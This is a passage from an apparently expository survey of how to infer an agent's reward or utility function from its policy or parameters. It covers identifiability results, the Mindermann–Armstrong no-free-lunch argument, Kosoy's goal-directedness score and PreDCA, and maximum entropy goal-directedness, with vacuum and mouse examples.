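In this formula, called the *inverse soft Bellman formula*, E is the average over possible next states. For a perfect optimiser, *V* is the largest action value in the state. The action values are in the parameters, but the transition probabilities, *γ* and *λ* have to come from elsewhere.

Given those, the stored values determine the expected reward for every state and action, with no ambiguity from potential shaping. Two programs with the same policy can therefore yield different rewards, which is an advantage of having the parameters and not just the behaviour. However, every table of action values corresponds to some reward, even a table from a training run that stopped halfway, and the formula turns errors in the values into errors in the reward. The result concerns only the selection objective, because a program that looks up the largest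 number in a table does no internal search.

A program that stores only probabilities leaves more open, because a probability depends on the difference between *Q* and *V*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rewrite the formula for this case as

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* ln *π*(*a*|*s*) − *γ* E[*v*(*s*′)] + *v*(*s*),

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. They prove that we can choose the values *v* freely, and that each choice gives exactly one reward for which *π* is the best policy and *v* is its value. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward has *nk* entries and the policy has *n*(*k* − 1) free numbers, so *n* numbers remain unknown. (Population genetics has a matching formula that relates the fitness of genotypes to their frequencies.)

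Suppose the vacuum heads for the dock with probability 0.8 from either place, with *γ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 1. Setting *v* to zero gives a reward of −0.22 for heading to the dock and −1.61 for heading to the floor, which are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. This rewards the vacuum for doing what it already does, much as the cost (*u* + *Kx*)² did for a controller. It also describes an agent whose choices don't depend on future rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an agent.

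If the reward instead depends only on where the vacuum is, the log-odds of heading for the dock, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, must equal 0.9 times the difference in value between the dock and the floor. The dock's value is therefore 1.54 higher than the floor's. If the vacuum were a perfect optimiser in the same environment, the stranger could infer only that the dock's reward was at least as high as the floor's.

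Restricting the reward to states also makes the hypothesis testable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give an exact condition for such a reward to exist, and another for it to be unique up to a constant. A reward on states alone can fit the vacuum's policy only if the vacuum heads for the dock with the same probability from the dock as from the floor. If those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.6, no such reward would fit. As with Kalman's test, passing is some evidence for that kind of objective.

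Economists have studied this ambiguity for longer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar, and stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model rather than any particular estimation method. A common remedy is to set the reward for one reference action to zero in every state. If heading for the floor is the vacuum's reference action, heading for the dock gets a reward of 1.39 and being at the dock gets nothing extra. This is the short-sighted explanation with a constant added, so the convention implicitly rules out the explanation based on the vacuum's location.

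*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the policy, then uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, or has a simple low-rank structure. Preferring sparse rewards would not identify the vacuum's reward, because rewarding it for being on the dock and rewarding it for heading there each take two nonzero entries out of four.

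### When the environment or the discount differs

The guarantee about rankings holds only for the environment and discount under which the agent chose its policy. In the raffle with a one-in-ten chance, a reward of 9 million for winning and minus 1 million for losing averages zero. Adding it to the machine's reward doesn't change how policies rank, so the stranger can't rule it out. But if the chance of winning rises to 11%, the same addition averages 100,000 per entry, and a system built to maximise the inferred reward would enter the raffle at almost any price. If the signs were reversed, the system would almost never enter.

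Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. A potential of 100,000 on the vacuum's floor makes no difference at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 the terms no longer cancel, and the vacuum gets a bonus of 1,000 each time it arrives on the floor or stays there.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between rewards. They remove shaping and redistribution, scale both rewards to the same size, and compare what is left. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some two rewards that fit the same policy in the original environment are at distance 1 in the new one. The same holds for any change in the discount, as long as actions affect what happens next. A related theorem shows that if someone assumes a slightly wrong environment or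 discount when inferring the reward, no bound on the error can be lower than 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are close to unrelated.

These results describe worst cases, which involve enormous rewards that happen to cancel. A stranger with some idea of the reward's form can exclude them. For example, if the vacuum's reward depends only on where it is, using a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred gap from 1.54 to 1.73, a modest error. The policy would fit the enormous rewards equally well, so excluding them depends on the assumption about the reward's form.

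Small errors in the policy itself can also matter. Suppose the navigation program picks the motorway with probability 0.334 and the other two routes with probability 0.333 each. Moving 0.001 of the probability from the motorway to the ferry makes the ferry appear to be the best route. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can rule out such reversals. Their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all their options, and they expect such agents to be rare. Someone with the parameters can read the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of trips, but imperfect training would still leave errors in those probabilities.

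### Evidence from several environments

The two explanations of the vacuum's behaviour predict different policies for a second vacuum with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward is for being on the dock, it arrives one step after the decision and is now discounted more heavily, so the probability of heading there falls from 0.80 to 0.68. The probability stays at 0.80 if the reward is for the act of heading there. Comparing the two vacuums' policies would therefore show which explanation is correct.

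Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discounts or environments can determine that reward up to a constant. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of one unknown value function, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With *n* states and *k* actions, this gives *nk* linear equations in 2*n* unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when a shaping potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in exactly the same way, because it is then impossible to tell from the two policies whether that change is present.

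Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a check that a computer can run. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which moves went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. They recovered the true reward up to a constant, and did so again when the two agents differed only in their discount factor. The check requires accurate transition probabilities, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the policies cause large errors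 in the reward.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to recover the reward if some part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent may get a higher reward on sunny days, but this will never show in its behaviour because its actions don't affect the weather.

A reward that is only partly known can still be enough to predict behaviour. In a grid with randomly changing wind, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from four agents facing different wind patterns, but what they inferred was enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. They also tested a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. The equations had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the inferred reward predicted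 the firm's best decisions when productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered all three weights exactly.

All of these results assume that the reward for an action in a given state is the same in every environment, which can fail in the raffle. If the machine gets 10 for winning, entering is worth 1 when the chance of winning is one in ten but 5 when it is one in two. Skalse and Abate therefore let the reward depend on the next state. A stranger who compared two raffles assuming that entering had a fixed reward might find that no reward fits both policies, or might find the wrong one.

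A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Suppose the vacuum runs for a fixed number of steps and nothing counts afterwards. On the last step only immediate reward matters, so the vacuum's action probabilities give the differences between the actions' immediate rewards in each place. One step earlier, the probabilities also reflect how much better it is to spend the last step on the dock than on the floor. That links the rewards in the two places and leaves only a constant unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove this for a wide class of environments, provided the reward stays the same over time and any final reward is known. The stranger needs the policy for every step, much as the gain schedule of a controller with a deadline was more informative than a single gain.

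Someone with only one set of parameters may not be able to use these results. Putting a fixed policy in a new environment shows what it does there, but not which policy its maker would have chosen for that environment. To recover the selection objective, they would need a second system that the maker optimised for the same reward under different conditions, such as the same company's vacuum for a house with stairs. A program that plans with an explicit model of its surroundings is easier to study, because they can edit the model or the discount factor, let the program plan again, and obtain as many policies as the equations require.

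## Why simplicity cannot separate a system's goals from its errors

The theorems about rewards and policies assume that we know how the agent turns a reward into behaviour, but often we do not. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student probably underestimated the work. But someone who assumed that the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student loves writing late at night. An assistant that acted on this inference could delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

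If a robot vacuum always heads for its dock, its maker may have wanted it to stay charged and programmed it correctly, or may have wanted it to clean the floor and got a sign wrong in the code. An observer cannot tell which is true without assuming that the maker succeeded.

### Any reward fits any policy

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a system as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the system's competence, errors and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment, so watching the system for longer would give the observer no new information.

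For any policy *π* and any reward *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*, namely the one that returns *π* whatever reward it receives. Evidence from several environments can identify an agent's reward when its behavioural model is known, but it need not help when the planner is unknown, because the planner could return the observed policy in each new environment too.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe three degenerate explanations that fit every policy. Their proof combines the *indifferent planner* with a reward of zero for everything, so the vacuum has no goal but heads for the dock anyway. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else, so the vacuum's only goal is to do what it already does. The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate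 reward. It fits if the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, so every move the vacuum makes goes against its goal.

Any other explanation also has an opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats a reward the way *p* treats its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, so a system that pursues *R* well behaves exactly like one that pursues −*R* as badly as possible. For the vacuum, which can head for the dock or the floor, all five of these explanations give the same policy:

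| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 for each step on the dock | Maximises the discounted total |
| Negated | −1 for each step on the dock | Minimises the discounted total |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns "head for the dock" for any reward |
| Greedy | 1 for heading to the dock, 0 for heading to the floor | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for heading to the dock, 0 for heading to the floor | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

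### Why a preference for short descriptions does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and show that the degenerate explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. An explanation such as "wants to stay charged and plans well" can therefore be at most slightly simpler than they are.

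Suppose that the shortest program for a policy is 10,000 bits long and that each small programming step takes at most 50 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy in one step. No fitting pair can therefore be shorter than 9,950 bits, or we would have a shorter program for the policy. Two steps turn the policy into the indifferent pair, wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. The greedy pair also takes two steps, and the anti-greedy pair takes one more to reverse the signs. All three are at most 10,150 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible fitting pair.

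This assumes a programming language in which the steps are short. The paper calls a language *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most *c* bits. Ordinary languages are *c*-reasonable for a small *c*, since the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that keeps track of the largest number so far. But someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right one, but only because the designer already knew it. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

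The negated pair is also hard to exclude because which explanation is shorter depends on whether the language makes it easier to write "largest" or "smallest". A difference of a few symbols could matter, because if we treat each extra bit as halving an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times likelier. Control engineers routinely minimise costs, and the same program for minimising a stored number is a competent minimiser if the number is a cost and a hopeless maximiser if it is a reward.

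In an appendix to the long version of their paper, Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that the result survives when simplicity counts running time as well as length. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner would ordinarily have to run the whole policy once for each action it considers, but the other two pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner receives the reward's source code, because it can then find the policy in that code and run it once. Penalising only complex rewards leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be, and penalising only complex planners leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

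Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because a reasonable account of a human has to specify every bias in detail. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may give different answers depending on the order of the questions.

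The weak point of this argument is that a human's policy is complex too. If a brain works by feeding a reward into a planner, the shortest program for its policy might do the same, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Armstrong replies that a reasonable pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. Nobody has found a simple way to calculate those shortfalls from the policy, so he expects them to add to the pair's length.

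Critics have also objected that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. A theory with no initial conditions, whose laws list every event, also fits all the evidence. Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that simplicity is a good guide to that. Splitting a known policy into goals and errors is a further step. This is a real difference, though physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating laws from initial conditions.

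### What the ambiguity costs

Suppose someone uses the inferred reward to build a new vacuum and runs it for 100 steps. The true reward might be 1 for each step on the dock and 0 for each step on the floor, or the other way round. However the vacuum divides its time, its totals under these two rewards add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or less. A vacuum built by someone who knew the true reward would get 100. The new vacuum's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible total, is therefore at least 50 under one of the rewards, compared with a maximum possible regret of 100.

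In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues proved the general version for agents that see a distorted copy of their reward. If the distortion can take any form, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. Their proof pairs each reward with its mirror image, as in the vacuum example. Mindermann and Armstrong apply the result to behaviour, which they treat as a distorted copy of what an optimal agent would do.

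The bound doesn't indicate how likely the worst case is. If the stranger had grounds to be 99% sure that the maker wanted the vacuum on the dock, always docking would have an expected regret of only 1. Simplicity can't justify that confidence, because the two rewards are about equally simple.

The observer can still predict behaviour just as well, since they know the policy from the start. Armstrong (2020) stresses in *Learning human preferences* that the result does not justify general scepticism. He expects that any simple quantity we extract from a policy, such as the components that explain most of its variation, will usually mix preferences, beliefs and biases.

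### Pinning down the planner

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner along with the rewards. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, which rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily in each one. But this doesn't rule out the negated pair, because an agent that maximises a reward in every task behaves the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward in every task. They therefore also tried assuming either that the agent is close to optimal or that the true rewards are available for some of its tasks.

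Shah and colleagues simulated twelve agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. A neural network served as the planner. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward this earned.

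When the network started as a near-optimal planner and then learned jointly with the rewards, acting on the inferred rewards achieved 86% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 3% when the network started untrained. Yet the untrained start predicted behaviour better. For the optimal agent, it correctly predicted 72% of actions in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the near-optimal start. A planner and reward can therefore predict behaviour well even when the reward is almost useless as a guide to the agent's goals.

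The method earned 90% on 1,000 tasks when given the true rewards for 7,000 others. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take this approach further. They accept the impossibility result and train a model directly on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, without describing the planner. The behaviour can be arbitrarily poor, but the examples must reveal something about the goal, and new behaviour must come from the same source as the examples. The model did almost as well as possible on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. The equivalent for a trained network would be to train many other networks in the same way, on rewards the researcher chooses, and learn from them how each reward affects the parameters.

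The difficulty in inferring an agent's goals comes from not knowing which errors to expect, rather than from irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards on offer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which reveals where that reward is. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the optimist than from the rational agent.

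### Whether seeing the internals helps

In a poker example from the long version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, Alice has a full house and must decide whether to call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose.

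Her program could distinguish the two. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable names are accurate, and a neural network has none. If the number labelled as her chance of winning in the second version is really Bob's, the same code describes someone who wants money and takes confidence for a bluff.

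Steven Byrnes asked in a comment on Armstrong's post whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong responded by distinguishing three levels of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge means knowing what the system outputs for every input. *White-box* knowledge means knowing the algorithm, as if we could step through a robot's source code with every name replaced by a random string. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds correct labels, so we know which part of the code holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

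Someone with a network's weights has complete white-box access, but no labels for its parts. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good way to choose between algorithms that behave alike, but not between ways of labelling their parts. Suppose a program has two modules that both take in observations and feed into a third, the action selector. We could call either of the two "beliefs" and the other "preferences". We could also redraw the boundaries so that "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass data along and the action selector does all the computation. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler to describe because nobody has to specify where the real modules begin and end. If "preferences" instead covers almost the whole program, the result is the greedy or anti-greedy planner.

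Armstrong proposes adding *structural assumptions* about beliefs and preferences, which the algorithm itself doesn't supply. Each assumption excludes some labellings. A minimal one is that observations update both beliefs and preferences, and that both affect the choice of action. A stronger one is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so observations should have less effect on them. For humans he would add many more, such as that shouting with a red face indicates anger, or that a sudden change in preferences accompanies a personal crisis.

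He doesn't know how many we would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for an algorithm to identify what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share too many mental processes to be separated this way. For instance, moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The algorithm would then treat the same psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict. People largely agree about what others want, and Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

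One objection in the discussion of the three levels was that preferences might be a function of many parts of the program rather than a module. Only onlookers would calculate this function, and it would be of no use to the robot's programmer. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, but thought they might still be a natural concept once they were well defined. If the objection is right, a search for the module that holds the goal could fail even in a system whose goals are easy to describe.

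Another objection was that modular programs are often shorter. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period. A description that separates each team's aim from its skills needs to change only the aim, whereas one that mixes them has to describe the play again. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that the question was worth testing experimentally. The hockey example shows that simplicity can favour a separate goal module when a system's goals change but its skills don't. It doesn't settle whether that module contains a goal or its opposite, because a team that tries to score would switch ends in the same way as a team that tries not to score but always picks the worst action for that aim.

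Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls David Lewis's 1974 version of this problem, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers points out that we can come much closer to complete knowledge of an AI system than of a brain. But to infer the system's goals from its algorithm, we would still need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a desire, and nobody has a complete one.

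Most existing theories look at the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Under one principle based on use, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This rules out the negated pair by assuming that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want. Applying the principle also requires knowing the system's beliefs, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves an agent's model of the world undetermined too. The choice of theory matters even for simple devices. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has a goal in a loose sense, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition rules this out.

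### When the optimisation process is known

All of these results depend heavily on the premise that the planner can be any function, which is often false for the selection objective of a trained network. The planner here is the training process, because it turns a reward into a set of parameters. Someone who has the training code, but not the reward, can check that training adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the reward, which means the planner is neither indifferent nor anti-greedy. If they also have the starting weights and the data, they can train on a candidate reward and check whether this produces the same network. A milder ambiguity remains between rewards that produce the same parameters, such as "reach a door" and "reach something red" in mazes where every door is red.

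A stranger who knows less about the system can still exclude the negated pair. It is enough to know that someone trained the network until it scored well, or that natural selection favoured the organism's ancestors, because either fact implies that the process raised the measure rather than lowered it. Some proposals for scoring candidate utility functions make a similar assumption by favouring functions that the system is competent at maximising.

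The pursued objective is harder to infer, because knowing the training process doesn't tell us what kind of planner it produced. If the maze network walks straight past a blue door, it may want red things, or it may want doors and fail to recognise a blue one. Someone looking at the weights might find a part that responds to red doors but not blue ones, but would still have to decide whether that part represents what the network wants or what it believes is a door. Mindermann and Armstrong see a related problem in attempts to explain human biases as the best use of limited thinking power in our ancestors' environment. Such explanations could tell us a lot about the planner, but they assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

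If the network searches through plans and selects among them by score, Hubinger and colleagues' definition partly settles what its objective is. The objective is whatever the search selects for, so a program that keeps the plans with the lowest score has a low score as its objective. This is also a structural assumption, though few people would dispute it. The definition helps only if researchers can find the search and work out what the score measures.

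## Proposals for scoring candidate utility functions against a known program

A researcher who cannot find a search process inside a program can still ask which utility function the program does unusually well on. Doing well is stronger evidence of a goal when fewer other programs would have done as well. Several proposals turn this idea into formulas that score a candidate utility function against a given program.

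### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, compares a program with random alternatives. The analyst picks a utility function *U* and a prior, which is a probability distribution over policies fixed in advance. Let *p* be the probability that replacing the program with a policy drawn from this prior would yield at least as much expected utility. The score is *g* = −log₂ *p*. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines the score using losses, so a policy does as well as the program if its loss is no larger.

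Suppose a robot vacuum makes ten moves, each to the dock or to the floor, and always chooses the dock. *U* counts the moves that end on the dock. Only the vacuum's own sequence does this well, so if the prior makes all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely, *p* is 1 in 1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If the vacuum had gone to the floor once, 11 sequences would do at least as well, and the score would be about 6.5 bits.

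The measure has no separate planner, so some degenerate explanations of behaviour score 0. If *U* counts moves to the floor instead, every sequence does at least as well as the vacuum's, so *p* is 1 and the score is 0. A constant utility also scores 0, because all policies tie.

A utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the program does and 0 to anything else is harder to exclude. It scores 10 bits here, and no utility function can score higher, because under any utility function the program does as well as itself.

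### Penalising complicated utility functions

Kosoy's remedy is to penalise complex utility functions. *PreDCA*, an outsider's overview of Kosoy's protocol based on the measure, gives the probability that a program has utility function *U* as proportional to 2^(−*K*(*U*))/*p*, where *K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U* in bits. This ranks utility functions by *g* − *K*(*U*), which also serves as a measure of how much of an agent the program is.

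*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 variant, derives the formula from Bayes' rule. Each extra bit of length halves the prior probability of *U*, and each extra bit of *g* doubles the likelihood. The doubling is an assumption, and the paper suggests that for humans the likelihood should fall again at very high scores, since people are intelligent but not perfect.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, Soto (2022) gives an example in which Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, in that order. Suppose the basket holds 16 different items and only these four are red. There are 43,680 ways to take four items in order, so wanting exactly this list scores 15.4 bits. Wanting red things scores only 10.8, because 24 of those ways use only red items. But specifying the list also takes 15.4 bits, whereas picking out "red" from, say, 32 simple properties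 takes 5. Subtracting these as a penalty leaves the list with 0 bits and red with 5.8, which makes red about 57 times as probable.

The list has a net score of zero because describing it subtracts as many bits as it adds. The same happens in general if the prior over policies favours simple ones, as Kosoy and Appel recommend. A policy whose shortest program has *n* bits then has a probability of about 2^(−*n*), so copying it exactly adds about *n* bits to the score and describing it subtracts about *n* bits.

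The penalty can fail badly with a uniform prior. Suppose a broken vacuum sits on its dock for 1,000 moves. A uniform prior over sequences gives it 1,000 bits for staying there. Describing the goal "stay on the dock" might take 50 bits, and subtracting them leaves 950, so the vacuum would seem to be an agent. A simplicity prior gives it at most about 50 bits before the penalty.

The penalty can also distinguish a goal from a copy of the behaviour only when the behaviour is more complicated than the goal. For a vacuum that always heads for the dock, "be on the dock" and "head for the dock" are about equally short.

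Even for complicated behaviour, the true utility function's margin over one that copies the policy exactly is at most about the length of the planner. Suppose a 500-bit planner, including its model of the environment, produces a policy from a 300-bit utility function. The policy then has a program of about 800 bits, so under a simplicity prior the true utility function can score at most about 800, or 500 after the 300-bit penalty for its length. The exact copy scores about 0 after its own penalty.

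Suppose the agent also makes a systematic error that takes 20 bits to describe, such as favouring whatever comes first on a list. If we treat the error as something the agent wants, the utility function becomes 20 bits longer, but its maximum score also rises by 20 bits. The formula then gives no clear basis for classifying the habit as an error. *Finding Goals in the World Model* is more optimistic, predicting that a lower *g* will explain irrationality better than extra clauses in the utility function would. The paper also expresses doubt that the two terms should have equal weight, and proposes finding the best weighting on simple test agents. A heavier penalty on length would favour classifying the habit as an error, but it would also favour classifying a genuine minor desire of the same length as one.

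### What nobody can compute, and what depends on the prior

No algorithm can compute *K*(*U*) for every *U*. Even without the penalty, estimating *g* by sampling soon becomes infeasible as the score rises. A score of 10 bits means that about one random policy in a thousand does as well, and a few thousand trials are enough to estimate that. A score of 100 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

Expected utility also depends on a second prior, over possible worlds, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes problems with the two obvious choices. If the analyst uses current beliefs about the world, the agent may be about to die, in which case no policy does much better than any other. If the analyst uses a prior that favours simple worlds, the score mostly reflects how well the agent would do in worlds too simple to be realistic.

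In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposes a later version that infers the agent's prior beliefs together with its utility function, and penalises the complexity of both. Changing the programming language changes the score by at most a constant. Kosoy argues, against Mindermann and Armstrong, that behaviour can be enough to infer a utility function, because a utility function that merely rewards following the agent's policy will typically score poorly.

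However, a stable score does not guarantee a stable utility function. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function, and expects stability only for very capable agents. She conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be essentially equivalent. According to a later note on the post, this is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

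### How PreDCA uses the score

Under PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), an AI would work out who its user is, infer that person's utility function, and maximise it. To find the user, it first needs to know which programs the universe is running, counting a person as one of them. A program is running if the world would look different had the program given a different output. For example, a certain primality test is running if something in the world would change were the test to reject 2^82,589,933 − 1.

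The AI then looks for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from existing. Infinitely many programs could produce a precursor's observed behaviour, so the AI picks the one with the highest *g* − *K*(*U*). It rejects candidates that have no close causal connection to it or whose *g* is outside the human range. Finally, it maximises the utility function the user had before the AI started, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

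Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the test finds the computations the universe has information about, which aren't always the ones it runs. For example, one program might try to prove a theory consistent while another tries to prove it inconsistent. At most one can succeed, so supposing a different output for either program changes what we expect from the other. The test may therefore count both as running when only one is, and the AI could end up scoring agents that don't exist.

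Soto also criticises the original framework's requirement that running more computations never makes things worse. This rules out preferences that many people have, such as preferring that a life of pure suffering not exist. A 2025 follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the requirement by changing how the framework determines which computations are running. The protocol itself, which Kosoy has renamed Physicalist Superimitation, was still informal in 2023.

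### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. (*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also builds on Dennett, but treats a system as if it were maximising the probability of a single goal event.)

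MacDermott and colleagues derive predicted behaviour from a utility function. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process, these are the maximum-causal-entropy policies at every temperature, including negative temperatures, where they do worse than chance. The analyst picks the policy that best predicts the system's actions. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the average log probability this policy gives to those actions, minus the average log probability under a uniform guess, summed over all decisions.

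In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of walking towards the cheese, and its average log-probability is −0.50 (using natural logarithms). Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

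Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because the analyst picks the best temperature each time. A simpler method would use the standard maximum-entropy formula at a fixed temperature. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, that method gives a log-probability of −0.13 with the original utility function and −0.018 with the doubled one, so the mouse would wrongly appear to have become more goal-directed.

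MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG also stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function. MEG is 0 if the system acts uniformly at random or if its actions can't affect the utility. It reaches its maximum when the system's policy is the unique best or unique worst policy. This maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a system that scores higher in a long task may not be more goal-directed than one that scores lower in a short task.

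MEG treats a system that reliably fails as being as goal-directed as one that reliably succeeds. For the vacuum that makes ten moves to the dock, the two measures give the following scores before any penalty, with MEG converted to bits:

| Utility function | Kosoy's *g* | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moves that end on the dock | 10 | 10 |
| Number of moves that end on the floor | 0 | 10 |
| The same for every outcome | 0 | 0 |
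| 1 for exactly the vacuum's moves, 0 otherwise | 10 | 10 |

For the second row, MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple fix of giving a negative sign to any system that does worse than chance. For the last row, they let the analyst restrict utility functions to chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions. Without such a restriction, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. The restriction helps less if the remaining variables reveal the actions, as the vacuum's position does.

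### When the utility function is unknown

If the analyst doesn't know what the system might be maximising, MEG is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen class. If the class contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three to try, since the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust its weights and the temperature to improve the predictions. This search may not find the best function in the class, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

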